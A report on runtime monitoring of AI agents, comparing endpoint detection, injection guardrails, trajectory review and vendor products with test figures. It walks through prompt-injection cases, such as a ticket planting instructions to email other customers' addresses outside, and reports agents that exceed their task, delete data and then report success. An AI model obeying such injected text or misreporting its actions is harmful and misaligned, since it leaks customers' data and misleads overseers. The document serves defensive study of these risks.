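# Runtime supervision of AI agents: which monitoring controls can be relied on now and which are still research

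## What runtime supervision is and what it means for a control to be ready

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps by calling ordinary software tools, such as a database query, a web browser, a command line or an email account. Runtime supervision means observing an agent while it is in use, judging what it does and interrupting it when needed. Training a model to behave well and testing it happen before release, and neither guarantees how the agent will behave each time it handles a customer's data.

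An agent usually involves two organisations, the developer that trained the model and the deployer that puts the agent to work. A retailer that deploys an agent controls its own databases and mail servers, but it typically rents the model and cannot look inside it. The software around the model is a separate component. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a call for evidence from the US standards institute, defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. That software is more commonly called the harness, the term used in the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers. The harness passes the model its context, runs its tool calls and keeps its memory.

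### One support ticket, from arrival to reply

Suppose a retailer deploys a customer support agent that reads tickets, queries a customer database and sends email. A customer writes that the retailer charged her twice for one order.

The harness first assembles the context, a block of text that contains the retailer's standing instructions, the ticket, a description of each available tool and anything useful from memory, and passes it to the model. The model writes out some reasoning, its chain of thought, and then a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies the details, here a customer lookup and an account number. So far the model has only produced text, and nothing has happened outside it. The harness then runs the query with the retailer's credentials and adds the result to the context. The model reads the updated context, finds two charges and writes another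 tool call, this time for an email that promises a refund. The harness sends the email. This loop continues until the model writes a closing answer instead of a tool call. The ordered record of what the agent read, reasoned and did is its trajectory.

Each handover in this loop is a point where a control can observe or intervene. A filter can scan the ticket before the model reads it. Whoever runs the model can read the chain of thought or attach an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numerical states rather than its text. The harness can refuse a tool call or hold it for approval. The database and the mail server can enforce their own limits, and the operating system can record processes, files and connections. After the reply is sent, a person or a second model can review the whole trajectory.

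A control's position affects which actions it can cover and what information it has about them. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can turn into an effect and identifies which positions cover each route. A gateway, a relay between the harness and its remote tools, has the full content of every request that passes through it, but in its simplest form it covers only one route. Permission checks inside the harness cover five and can use the tool's name, its arguments and the session. The kernel, the core of the operating system, could in principle cover 13, but it records only events such as "this process opened that file", without the tool or task behind them, and mixes in the activity of unrelated programs. Most of these counts come from analysing designs, and the experiments tested only four of the routes. The one kernel-level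 product in the experiments checked seven of 15 test actions, well short of what its position would allow.

### Hijacking, overreach and misuse

The support agent can do harm for three different reasons, and a control that addresses one may be useless against another.

Outsiders can hijack the agent through prompt injection, in which the agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as instructions. If a stranger's ticket contains a line telling the agent to look up other customers and email their details elsewhere, the model receives that line in the same stream as the retailer's instructions, with nothing that reliably separates the two. The Frontier Model Forum describes the same attack on a personal email agent. It also reports a proposal that no high-risk agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a channel to the outside. The support agent has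 all three because its job requires them.

The agent can also exceed its task without an attacker. For example, if the account lookup fails, the agent might try customers with similar names and paste a stranger's address into the reply. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber describes agents that delete data or change a configuration when nobody intended it, and sometimes then report that everything went fine. Zack Korman of Embroidery, another security firm, adds that the risk rises steeply when someone gives an agent a long, difficult task and leaves it unattended. These are practitioners' accounts and don't establish how often such failures happen.

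Finally, the agent's own user can misuse it. An employee at the retailer asks for the home address of a former partner, and the agent looks it up. Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies describes an agent that installs software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both.

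OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, published in January 2025 for an agent that worked in a web browser, already made this division. It listed injected instructions on third-party websites, model mistakes that are hard to reverse, and harmful tasks requested by the user. Its remedies were to refuse high-risk tasks, ask for confirmation before critical actions, and actively monitor the agent. The card for the later o3 version described the model's mistakes as actions misaligned with the user's intent, which distinguishes them from harm that the user wants.

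An injection guardrail is a filter meant to detect prompt injection or forbidden content before the agent acts on it or sends it. It targets hijacking. When the agent merely overreaches, there is no hostile text to detect. The guardrail helps against misuse only if the request or reply contains content it recognises as forbidden.

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software that records processes, files and connections on a machine, flags suspicious activity and can stop it. It looks for harmful effects, whatever their cause. But an AI support agent that leaks data through a permitted query and a permitted email may leave nothing suspicious on the machine for EDR to flag.

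Limits on what the agent may do also work the same way whatever the cause of a harmful action. If the database tool returns only the record of the customer named on the ticket, a hijacked agent cannot send the whole customer list to an outsider, because it never receives the list. But the same limit does not stop an employee from getting his former partner's record by opening a ticket in that person's name.

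In trajectory review, a second model reads the agent's trajectory and flags actions that the agent's user or operator did not authorise, which makes it the natural control for overreach. It can also detect a hijacking from its effects on the agent's actions. To detect misuse, the reviewer needs the retailer's own rules, because an agent that obeys a prying employee is doing what its user asked.

### Observing, judging and intervening

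Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines its subject as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or escalates to a person. These are separate jobs, and many products sold as "monitoring" do only some of them. A log records what the agent does, and a classifier that raises an alert also judges it, but neither stops the agent from sending an email.

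That last job matters a good deal for the support agent. Partnership on AI classifies sending communications as irreversible and access to sensitive personal data as high-stakes. A reviewer who finds the leaked address an hour later can warn the customer and tighten the rules, but can't recall the email. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend human control points throughout: live monitoring with the power to interrupt, mandatory approval at decision points, and auditing and reversal afterwards.

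Judging can be deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic control is a fixed rule enforced outside the model, such as a blocked network address, and gives the same answer each time. A probabilistic control, such as an injection guardrail, activation probe or trajectory reviewer, estimates whether something is harmful and is wrong at some rate. A deterministic control can also be wrong, since a badly written mail rule fails the same way every time. Toyoda and colleagues make the related point that an action can pass through a checkpoint without the checkpoint making the right decision about it. The Frontier Model Forum wants both forms. It warns against relying on detection alone while research on prompt injection is still maturing, and doubts that fixed rules alone leave an agent useful enough.

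Three numbers describe how often a probabilistic control is wrong. For example, if 10 of 200 tickets contain an injection and the other 190 are harmless, a filter might flag 8 of the injected tickets and 19 of the harmless ones, or 27 in total.

- Recall is the share of bad cases caught: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases flagged: 19 of 190, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 8 of 27, or about 30%.

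Most of a filter's alarms can be false even if it has reasonable recall and a modest false-positive rate, and the share of false alarms grows as attacks become rarer.

### Four senses of "ready"

In its call for evidence, NIST asked about the maturity of agent security methods "in research and in practice". That distinction is useful but too coarse for choosing a control. Vendors, developers and researchers can mean four different things when they call a control ready.

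In the plainest sense, a control is ready when a deployer can buy it. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026) reports the general availability of a product that watches both the harness and the kernel and that allows an agent's action, holds it for approval or blocks it. Sysdig's early figure is about seven kernel-level processes for every action in an agent's own log. That is a fair argument for watching the kernel, but it doesn't measure how many harmful actions the product catches or how many harmless ones it holds up.

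A control may instead run at scale somewhere. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor that OpenAI built on its GPT-5.4 Thinking model and uses across its standard internal deployments. After each session ends, the monitor reviews the agents' tool use and reasoning for conduct that conflicts with the user's intent or company rules, and passes suspicious cases to people. This is good evidence that trajectory review is feasible for a company with OpenAI's resources and access to its own models' reasoning, but the retailer has neither.

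Someone may also have measured the control's effectiveness, but how far the result can be relied on depends on the test. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper by a guardrail's own makers, reports a recall of 0.999 on Russian-language prompt injections but warns against treating this as an independent estimate, because the model had seen part of the test set. The mix of test material can also change the result. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audits a defence for a common standard that connects agents to tools. The detector reached 94.77% recall at an 11.70% false-positive rate on the whole collection. When duplicates and added wrapping were removed, leaving 1,255 distinct texts, recall fell to 85.84% and the false-positive rate rose to 21.13%.

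The most demanding meaning of "ready" is that someone independent has confirmed the measurement on material the maker did not choose. Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M, a public injection classifier, passes the easiest of these tests but fails this one. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), it caught 90% of malicious texts but also flagged 69% of harmless ones. It judged each text without the user's question, so ordinary how-to instructions looked like an attack. At that rate it would flag about 131 of the retailer's 190 harmless tickets. In the same comparison, a public classifier from the security firm ProtectAI caught 88.8% of malicious texts and flagged only 7% of harmless ones. The comparison comes from researchers with a rival detector to promote, so it is an outside test but not a disinterested one.

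ProtectAI's good result also did not carry over to legal contracts. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested several guards on attacks placed in contracts. The first version of ProtectAI's classifier caught 29 of 280 harmful items, and 28 of those 29 were variants of a single kind of attack. The two papers may not have tested the same version, so the figures don't strictly contradict each other, but a law firm would still be unwise to buy the classifier based on the better result.

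Most controls have not been independently tested. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and judged runtime monitoring the most mature way of enforcing safe behaviour on agents. However, they gave the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, and each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. In one of those studies, a control stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents finished fewer than one task in 20 both safely and correctly. A retailer that looked only at the blocking rate would therefore overestimate how useful the control is.

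### Four views, and what divides them

The six agencies consider the available tooling and standards immature, and practitioners disagree about which controls to rely on. Some would extend the security tools that organisations already run, especially EDR, arguing that an agent is still software on a machine. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents to NIST's request widely agreed that the fundamentals of cybersecurity still apply to agents but need adapting. Others would screen what agents read and write, to catch the hostile ticket before the agent acts on it. A third group expects some attacks to get past any filter and would rather limit what the agent can do. A fourth group thinks only another model can follow an agent's conduct closely enough to notice when it does something nobody authorised.

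Most of the disagreement is about three questions. The first is whether good test results hold up in use, which matters for both screening and model review because both are probabilistic. The second is whether supervision acts before the harm is done and covers every agent an organisation is running. Controls that work from finished sessions or from a single machine do worst on this question. The third is whether agents' reasoning will stay readable to anyone besides the developer. Losing that readability would affect model review most, while a rule about which addresses the mail tool may write to would work as before.

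## The case for extending existing security tools to agents

The retailer's support agent is a program on a server. It signs in to the customer database with an account and reaches the model and the mail server over a network. The retailer's security team already monitors servers, accounts and networks, so people who favour extending existing tools see no need to build a new monitoring system for a program just because it uses a language model.

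The Australian Signals Directorate and five other government agencies support this view in *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, joint guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released on 1 May. They tell organisations to handle AI security within their established cyber security frameworks. They argue that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems and face many of the same threats, so an organisation can apply the identity management, continuous monitoring and incident response it already has. They think this matters especially for agents, because autonomy amplifies ordinary weaknesses such as an account with too many permissions.

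CrowdStrike (2026), an endpoint vendor, argues in its announcement of Falcon Guardian that agents may reason at the AI layer but act through the operating system, where they touch files, credentials and networks. An attacker can phrase an injection in endless ways, and a filter has to recognise each of them, but a program that steals saved passwords still has to open the file that holds them. EDR also needs nothing from the model's developer. The retailer owns the server, so it can install the software this week and keep it if it switches models next year.

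Existing security tools also have a staffing advantage. The retailer probably has someone who knows how to respond to an endpoint alert overnight, but probably has nobody with comparable experience of activation probes. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* lists Microsoft's endpoint and insider-risk products among the off-the-shelf ways to record what agents do, but offers no evidence on how well they work.

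### How endpoint detection works

EDR focuses on behaviour because an intruder can easily alter malware so that it no longer matches any known file. Suppose the support agent also has a command line for opening attachments, and a malicious ticket leads it to download and run a program. EDR would handle this in six steps.

1. A sensor on the server, part of which usually runs in the kernel, receives a notice whenever a process starts, opens a sensitive file or makes a network connection.
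2. The sensor adds the time, the account and the exact command to each notice and sends the resulting stream of events to the vendor's analysis service. Nearly all of these events are harmless.
3. The service links each process to the one that started it, which produces a process tree. Here the harness started a command shell, the shell started a download tool, and the shell then ran the downloaded file. The new program opened the saved passwords and connected to an address that no machine in the company had contacted before.
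4. A detection rule matches a fixed pattern, such as a newly downloaded program that reads stored passwords. A behavioural model instead scores how far the whole sequence departs from normal activity. A legitimate backup tool could set off the rule.
5. The service groups the related events into an alert, gives it a severity and passes it to an analyst.
6. The software or the analyst kills the process and everything it started, or isolates the machine by cutting every network connection except the one to the EDR service. Isolation works even if the analyst has overlooked a process. It also stops every other ticket on that server.

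None of these steps depends on the program being an AI agent, which is the point its advocates want to make.

Identity logs record each sign-in, including the account, time, network address and authentication method. Central log analysis, usually done in a SIEM (security information and event management) product, collects endpoint, identity, cloud and mail logs in one place and searches across them.

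One record often contains what another lacks. MITRE (2025), a US non-profit research organisation, tests security products by re-enacting real intrusions, and Sophos' *Game of clones* (2025) describes what that vendor's tools recorded in one of these tests. The simulated intruder entered the company's cloud console with a stolen session. The sign-in came from an unfamiliar address, showed no second authentication factor, and was immediately followed by a burst of browsing through cloud services. When the intruder sent commands to several machines, the cloud log recorded that they were sent but by default omitted their content, which EDR on the machines captured.

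Existing security tools help with supervising agents only if the logs show which agent took each action. If a support agent shares an account with the nightly billing job, nobody can tell from the identity log which of the two read a customer's record. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity, and organisations to regularly compare the agents they are running with a registry of approved ones.

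### One misdirected email in four logs

An agent can also fail without an attacker or a downloaded program. For example, when a customer named Ann Lee asks for her order history, the agent might email it to a different Ann Lee.

| Record | What it contains afterwards | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| EDR on the server | The harness process, with its usual connections to the model provider, the database and the mail server | The email's text and usually its recipient, because encryption hides the traffic |
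| Identity log | Successful sign-ins by the agent's account from its usual server | Which customer the agent was serving |
| Database log | One query for one customer's orders, within the account's permissions | Where the result went |
| Mail log | The sender, recipient, time and size of one message | Whether the recipient was entitled to the contents |

Every log entry looks like those for the previous hundred tickets. Central analysis could in principle catch the error with a rule that compares each email's recipient with the address on the customer record the agent had just read. The database log would have to include the customer number, both logs would need a common session identifier, and someone at the retailer would have to write the rule. A vendor would struggle to supply a ready-made rule because it depends on how this retailer stores its customers' addresses. A retailer able to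 write the rule would also do better to enforce it in the mail tool before the email is sent, which would limit the agent's permissions rather than detect its errors.

A larger leak would be easier to spot. If the agent had exported 40,000 order histories, the volume alone would stand out in the database log. In the simulated intrusion, Sophos' product flagged a suspected theft from cloud storage because someone had retrieved many files in quick succession. The hardest cases to detect are single mistakes that match ordinary work in size and form.

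The main limit of this approach is that the process, the credential and the destination can all be legitimate while the harm lies in a purpose that no sensor on the machine records. Security teams have long had the same problem with human staff. Sophos notes that several of the intruder's commands also appeared in the legitimate administrators' work during the same exercise. Its analysts judged the intruder's commands suspicious because they came from a remote session with an outside address, on a machine where people rarely ran such commands. Much of that context is missing with an agent, which works from the same server under the same account all day and may legitimately run an unusual command for an unusual task.

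According to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, MITRE dropped one of its seven protection tests because it was too difficult to distinguish legitimate administration from malicious actions, even though MITRE had scripted the attack itself. In that test, an attacker altered the trust settings between identity systems.

The six agencies concede the point as well. In one of their scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a procurement agent, inherits the agent's excessive access, and then modifies contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because everything happened under a trusted identity, which delays detection. The agencies also warn that governance designed for human actors does not always carry over to agents. Their advice to treat agents as part of cyber security therefore does not mean that today's security tools are enough. For now they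 recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which on a strict reading would rule out the retailer's support agent.

### Products that join the agent's log to the machine's

Endpoint vendors have responded by trying to record why an agent acted. Their 2026 products collect the agent's own log, which includes the user's request and each tool call, and link it to the operating-system events that followed. An analyst can then trace the user's request to the tool call, the process, and the file or network connection.

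Sysdig's AI Defense compares an agent's account of its actions with what it actually did. Loris Degioanni, the company's technology chief, told Help Net Security that the agent's account is useful context but not evidence, and that a mismatch between the account and the actions is itself a detection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend comparing agents' reports with system logs, using several independent monitoring systems. This should help with a problem practitioners complain about, agents that delete data and then report success. It would not help Ann Lee, because the agent reported sending an email and did send one.

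Help Net Security's *SentinelOne brings runtime threat detection and response to AI agents* describes a feature called intent drift detection, which also compares what someone asked an agent to do with what the agent did, and flags a gap between them. This is closer to the check the support agent requires. It would plausibly catch an agent that received a question about a refund and exported the customer list. The misdirected email is harder to catch because the agent sent Ann Lee's orders, as requested. To flag it, the product would have to identify which Ann Lee wrote the ticket.

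The products also differ in how they intervene. Sysdig says its software kills the process if a forbidden action gets past the policy check. It also considers what a credential can reach, so it treats reading a production system's key as an incident but reading a test system's key as noise. SentinelOne says it can stop one agent mid-action while the rest of the workflow continues. If that works as described, the retailer would not have to isolate a whole server to stop one bad ticket.

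Coverage depends on the agent. CrowdStrike says that Falcon Guardian finds known and unknown agents on supported Windows, macOS and Linux machines, but it promises to link prompts to system activity only for "supported agents". A retailer that built its own harness would need to confirm that its agent is supported. CrowdStrike's central gateway for AI traffic was still in pre-beta testing on 1 September 2026, with general release planned for the fourth quarter. SentinelOne claims to cover agents that run on Salesforce, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic platforms, where customers have no server of their own to install a sensor on.

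CrowdStrike says that agents generate orders of magnitude more telemetry than traditional applications or human users, and that the cost of sending it to another company's SIEM can rise sharply. CrowdStrike sells its own SIEM, so it benefits commercially from this claim. The six agencies, which have no such interest, describe a similar problem. They say agent logs are large, repetitive and loosely structured, which makes it hard to extract meaningful information from them.

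These product descriptions come from the vendors, and none of the three announcements gives a recall or false-positive rate. There is good reason to ask for both, because the kernel-level product that Toyoda and colleagues tested fell well short of its potential coverage.

### What independent testers have measured

The underlying endpoint products have been tested much more thoroughly. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of attackers' techniques called ATT&CK, evaluates products by re-enacting a real attack group's documented methods step by step. For each step, it records whether the product reported the activity and how informative the report was.

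MITRE published its most recent Enterprise results on 10 December 2025, covering two scenarios. One imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks employees into giving up access and then moves into cloud systems. The other imitated Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group. This was the first round to include attacks within cloud infrastructure, and it put more weight than earlier rounds on blocking attacks in real time. Eleven vendors took part: Acronis, AhnLab, CrowdStrike, Cyberani, Cybereason, Cynet, ESET, Sophos, Trend Micro, WatchGuard and WithSecure.

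Near-perfect results in MITRE's 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise evaluation show that a well-prepared product can detect a well-documented attack, but not how the same product performs with a retailer's ordinary settings. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) reports that several vendors claimed 100% detection and coverage, and Techzine puts the average score at almost 100%. IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR* explains that MITRE publishes no scores, only raw counts for each step, which others, usually the vendors, turn into percentages. The German magazine calls the evaluation an open-book test. MITRE names the adversary months in advance, and vendors configure their products for that scenario. They may also adjust the configuration during the test, as long as MITRE marks the change.

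The less flattering results are more useful to a buyer. Forrester found that CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced only a handful of detections per scenario because they combined related alerts into cases. Sophos and Trend Micro produced hundreds, many of them low or medium priority. In one protection test that contained only harmless activity, Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos each blocked some of it. Many vendors also missed activity on devices that didn't have their software installed.

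Both scenarios imitated human intruders, and neither tested the supervision of an AI agent. The results therefore support the claim that EDR can catch a downloaded program that steals passwords, but they have no bearing on the misdirected email. They also leave out much of the market. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, counts 30 participants in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne withdrew from the 2025 round. All three said they wanted to prioritise product development, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), though experts suspected that the test's growing reputation as a promotional exercise also played a part. Of the three companies with the agent products described above, only CrowdStrike took part that year.

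In a newer test, AV-Comparatives (2026), an Austrian testing company, ran a 14-stage attack against products in detection-only mode and added harmless administrative work to see how many false alarms each product raised. It certified nine products in May but does not name those that failed, so a buyer cannot tell whether a missing product did badly or never entered. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (September 2026) reports that 11 of 14 products reached a 92% threshold across 50 attack scenarios. The testers used AI to help build the attack software, but the products were again defending against an intruder.

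SE Labs, a British testing company, expects to publish the results of a new programme called PIVOT in January 2027. Poireault reports that the participants include CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos, and that Gartner and Forrester analysts will examine the evidence before publication. PIVOT should distinguish products that interrupt an attack before serious harm from those that raise an alert but let the attacker continue. This distinction is more useful than whether a product detected anything, and buyers of agent products could also ask about it. But PIVOT also imitates known attack groups, so its results will mostly reflect the performance of the endpoint sensor, not the new layer that interprets an agent's requests.

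### What a trusted sensor can break

Even a mature, widely deployed control carries risks. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to the detection content that its Windows sensor reads. The content referred to 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20, so the sensor tried to read memory beyond those inputs. In an ordinary program, that error would have closed only one application, but it crashed the whole machine because part of the sensor runs in the kernel.

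Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but machines that kept crashing on restart often could not download the fix, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Some customers had delayed new versions of the sensor so that others would find the faults first, but those settings did not apply to detection content, which went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases for content and gave customers more control over when they receive it.

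A kernel sensor's position gives it wide coverage, but it also let one bad file stop so many computers. Agent products add another risk of disruption because they make more decisions about what to block. Three established vendors blocked harmless activity even in a test they had prepared for. When a product wrongly blocks the support agent, a customer doesn't get her refund. Sysdig's policies only send alerts at first and start blocking when the buyer's team is ready, so a retailer has time to count the false alarms before they stop any work.

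The retailer also has to decide what the agent should do if the sensor fails. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop by default and escalate to a person when a situation is uncertain. Under that advice, the agent would stop when the sensor failed and tickets would go unanswered until someone repaired the sensor, so the retailer would need enough staff to answer the urgent ones by hand.

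## The case for screening what agents read and write

EDR reacts to what an agent does on a machine. Supporters of screening want the retailer to stop a hijacking earlier, before the agent runs its first unauthorised query. They place an injection guardrail between a hostile ticket and the model, and usually a second filter between the model and the outside world.

Their argument is largely practical. A guardrail needs only the text, so it works with a rented model from any developer and keeps working if the retailer switches to another. It can also be very small. The smallest version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, the successor to Prompt-Guard-86M, has 22 million parameters (the numbers set during training), while large language models have billions. Installation is quick too. Help Net Security's *Arcjet brings security controls and audit trails to AI agents* describes a product that detects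 injections, removes personal data and plugs into agent frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others. A retailer that built its harness on one of these frameworks could probably have the filter running within days.

Many attackers reuse wording that has worked before, which is what a trained filter detects best. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* concludes that the best public classifiers already catch most surface-level attacks.

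### One malicious ticket, four checks

Suppose a stranger submits a ticket about a broken kettle. Further down, the stranger has written instructions for the agent to look up the last 50 customers and email their addresses to an outside account.

A trained classifier usually checks the ticket first. Its makers train a small model on thousands of texts, each labeled as an attack or harmless. The model converts the ticket into numbers that represent its wording and meaning, then uses them to compute a score between 0 and 1. The harness blocks the ticket if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless tickets, so a figure for recall (the share of attacks caught) means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. The kettle ticket scores high if it resembles attacks in the training data, but it may pass if the stranger has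 written the instruction as a routine note from the returns department.

*Gate AI* (2026), a paper by a guardrail's developers, describes one way to reduce this weakness. Several classifiers score the text separately, a slower second stage can analyse it further, and a single rule combines the results.

A larger model can also judge the ticket against a written policy. The retailer might write that customers may ask about their own orders but not for other people's details. The harness gives the judge the policy and the ticket, and the judge returns a verdict, sometimes with a reason. New wording matters less here because the judge compares the request with a rule, and the retailer can change the rule without retraining anything. But a larger model is slower and costs more. It also reads the attacker's text, so an injection can mislead the judge as well as the agent.

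If the ticket passes, the harness can mark it as untrusted before the agent reads it. Microsoft calls this spotlighting, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that the company uses it alongside its detection product, Prompt Shields. The harness can simply put the ticket between tags, or it can replace every space in the ticket with an unusual character. The standing instructions tell the model to treat text in this form as material to read and never as a command. Marking makes the model less likely to obey the line about the 50 customers, but it doesn't block anything. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of evidence from 2023 to 2025, finds that separating text in this way helps but is not yet reliable.

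If the agent obeys anyway, it queries the database and drafts the email. An outgoing filter then searches the draft for secrets and personal data. Card numbers and access keys have fixed formats that a simple pattern can match, and a small model can pick out names and street addresses. An email containing 50 addresses is easy to flag, but one containing a single address is much harder to judge, because the agent routinely and legitimately sends customers their own addresses. The order history that went to the wrong Ann Lee would pass the filter, because it contains exactly what a correct email would contain.

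Agents can also leak data without sending an email, by opening a web address that contains the data. The Frontier Model Forum says developers have built link checks to prevent this, which stop an agent from automatically opening any address that isn't already publicly indexed.

The retailer also has to decide what to do with a flagged ticket, and deleting it can keep the agent from doing its job. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) covers an experiment by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden in which a detection tool called PromptGuard discarded every document it flagged. Under one attack, PromptGuard stopped slightly more injections than the researchers' own defence, but the agent finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks because the tool had discarded the data the agent needed. If the retailer deletes the kettle ticket, it may lose a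 real complaint. It would do better to send flagged tickets to a person, or to let the agent answer them without access to the database.

### How well named guardrails perform

The most impressive scores often come from tests that contain only attacks. A filter that flagged every text would score 100% on such a test. The near-perfect Russian-language recall in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* is one example of these scores. On English injections, the guardrail caught 88%, while a larger rival, YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B, caught 90%. The paper says that readers should consider recall together with how much harmless text the guardrail blocks.

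Tests that mix attacks with harmless text give a better idea of what a retailer would experience. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) tested the 22-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2 on 524 texts. It caught 110 of the 248 malicious ones, a recall of 44%, and flagged 14 of the 276 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of about 5%. A filter made of 75 fixed text patterns caught only 14% of the attacks. Prompt Guard 2's alarms were usually right on this material, but it would let more than half of the attacks reach the agent.

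A general safety filter is a poor substitute for one built to detect injections. Llama Guard 3 1B, a Meta model that mainly detects forbidden content, caught 43.7% of malicious texts in the comparison where ProtectAI's classifier did well. It also flagged 45.9% of harmless texts, so its flags were almost useless for telling the two apart.

General filters can also flag far too much harmless text when screening for harmful content, the task they were built for. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) reports that IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 54.9% of 532 texts that the compilers of a public safety collection had labelled harmless. Semalith, the much smaller classifier that the paper promotes, flagged 47.4% of the same texts. The test covered harmful content and not injections, but a retailer that buys one product to detect both would have to accept both error rates.

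Screening tools have the most trouble with harmless text that looks like an attack. For example, a customer might write, "Ignore my previous message and send the refund to my new card." *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit from ProtectAI, on a collection with many such lookalikes. When the threshold was set so that LLM Guard flagged 5% of harmless texts, it caught 0.29% of attacks. At 1%, it caught none. As with ProtectAI's classifier on legal contracts, the result reflects the test material as much as the product. Support tickets are full of requests and complaints, so they probably resemble this collection more than encyclopaedia pages do.

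In every one of these comparisons, the researchers tested their own detector against others, which gave them a reason to choose material that suits it. Competitors can also score badly for technical reasons. The HiveTraceGuard-Pro paper acknowledges that a competitor's unexpectedly low score may come from the software that connected it to the test.

The added delay is usually small. HiveTraceGuard-Pro had a median of 14.3 milliseconds per check, though it took 32.75 milliseconds under different server settings. Prompt Guard 2 took about 49 milliseconds in the 524-text comparison, but its slowest 5% of checks took 324 milliseconds or more. *Gate AI* reports a median of 53 milliseconds and an average of 104, with the slowest 5% taking 571 or more. At that average, an agent that reads 20 tool results while handling a ticket would spend about two seconds on screening. Someone waiting for an email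 wouldn't notice the delay, but a caller talking to a voice agent might.

### Attack success with and without safeguards

The retailer cares more about how often an injection gets the agent to do something harmful than about a filter's recall. That rate also depends on how well the model resists injections. Developers measure it and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

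Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives some of the most detailed figures. The coding and computer-use tests added only a filter that inspects tool results before the model acts on them. The browser test added that filter and a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded with the models' extended reasoning on.

| Task | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
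|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Coding | Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Browser use | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Browser use | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Browser use | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |

The browser results are the best evidence for screening in any of these sources. Without filters, attackers hijacked Mythos 5, a very capable model, in nearly a third of attempts, and the two filters together stopped all of these attacks. The filter on incoming text achieved much less alone. It made almost no difference to Mythos 5 in coding, where scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 8 to 11 out of 40 with the filter on.

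It makes sense to combine a check on incoming text with a check on outgoing actions because they inspect different things. If one filter misses 10% of attacks and another misses 20%, and their mistakes are unrelated, 2% of attacks get past both. If they tend to miss the same attacks, up to 10% get through. Two classifiers that read the same ticket are more likely to share mistakes than a pair in which one reads the ticket and the other reads the resulting database query.

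The quality of the filters also matters, because an organisation can have safeguards in place and gain almost nothing from them. In an earlier Anthropic test of its browser extension, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

Most of these safeguards run inside Anthropic's own products. A retailer that rents the model and builds its own harness shouldn't assume it gets them, so the figures without safeguards are the safer guide unless it installs its own filters.

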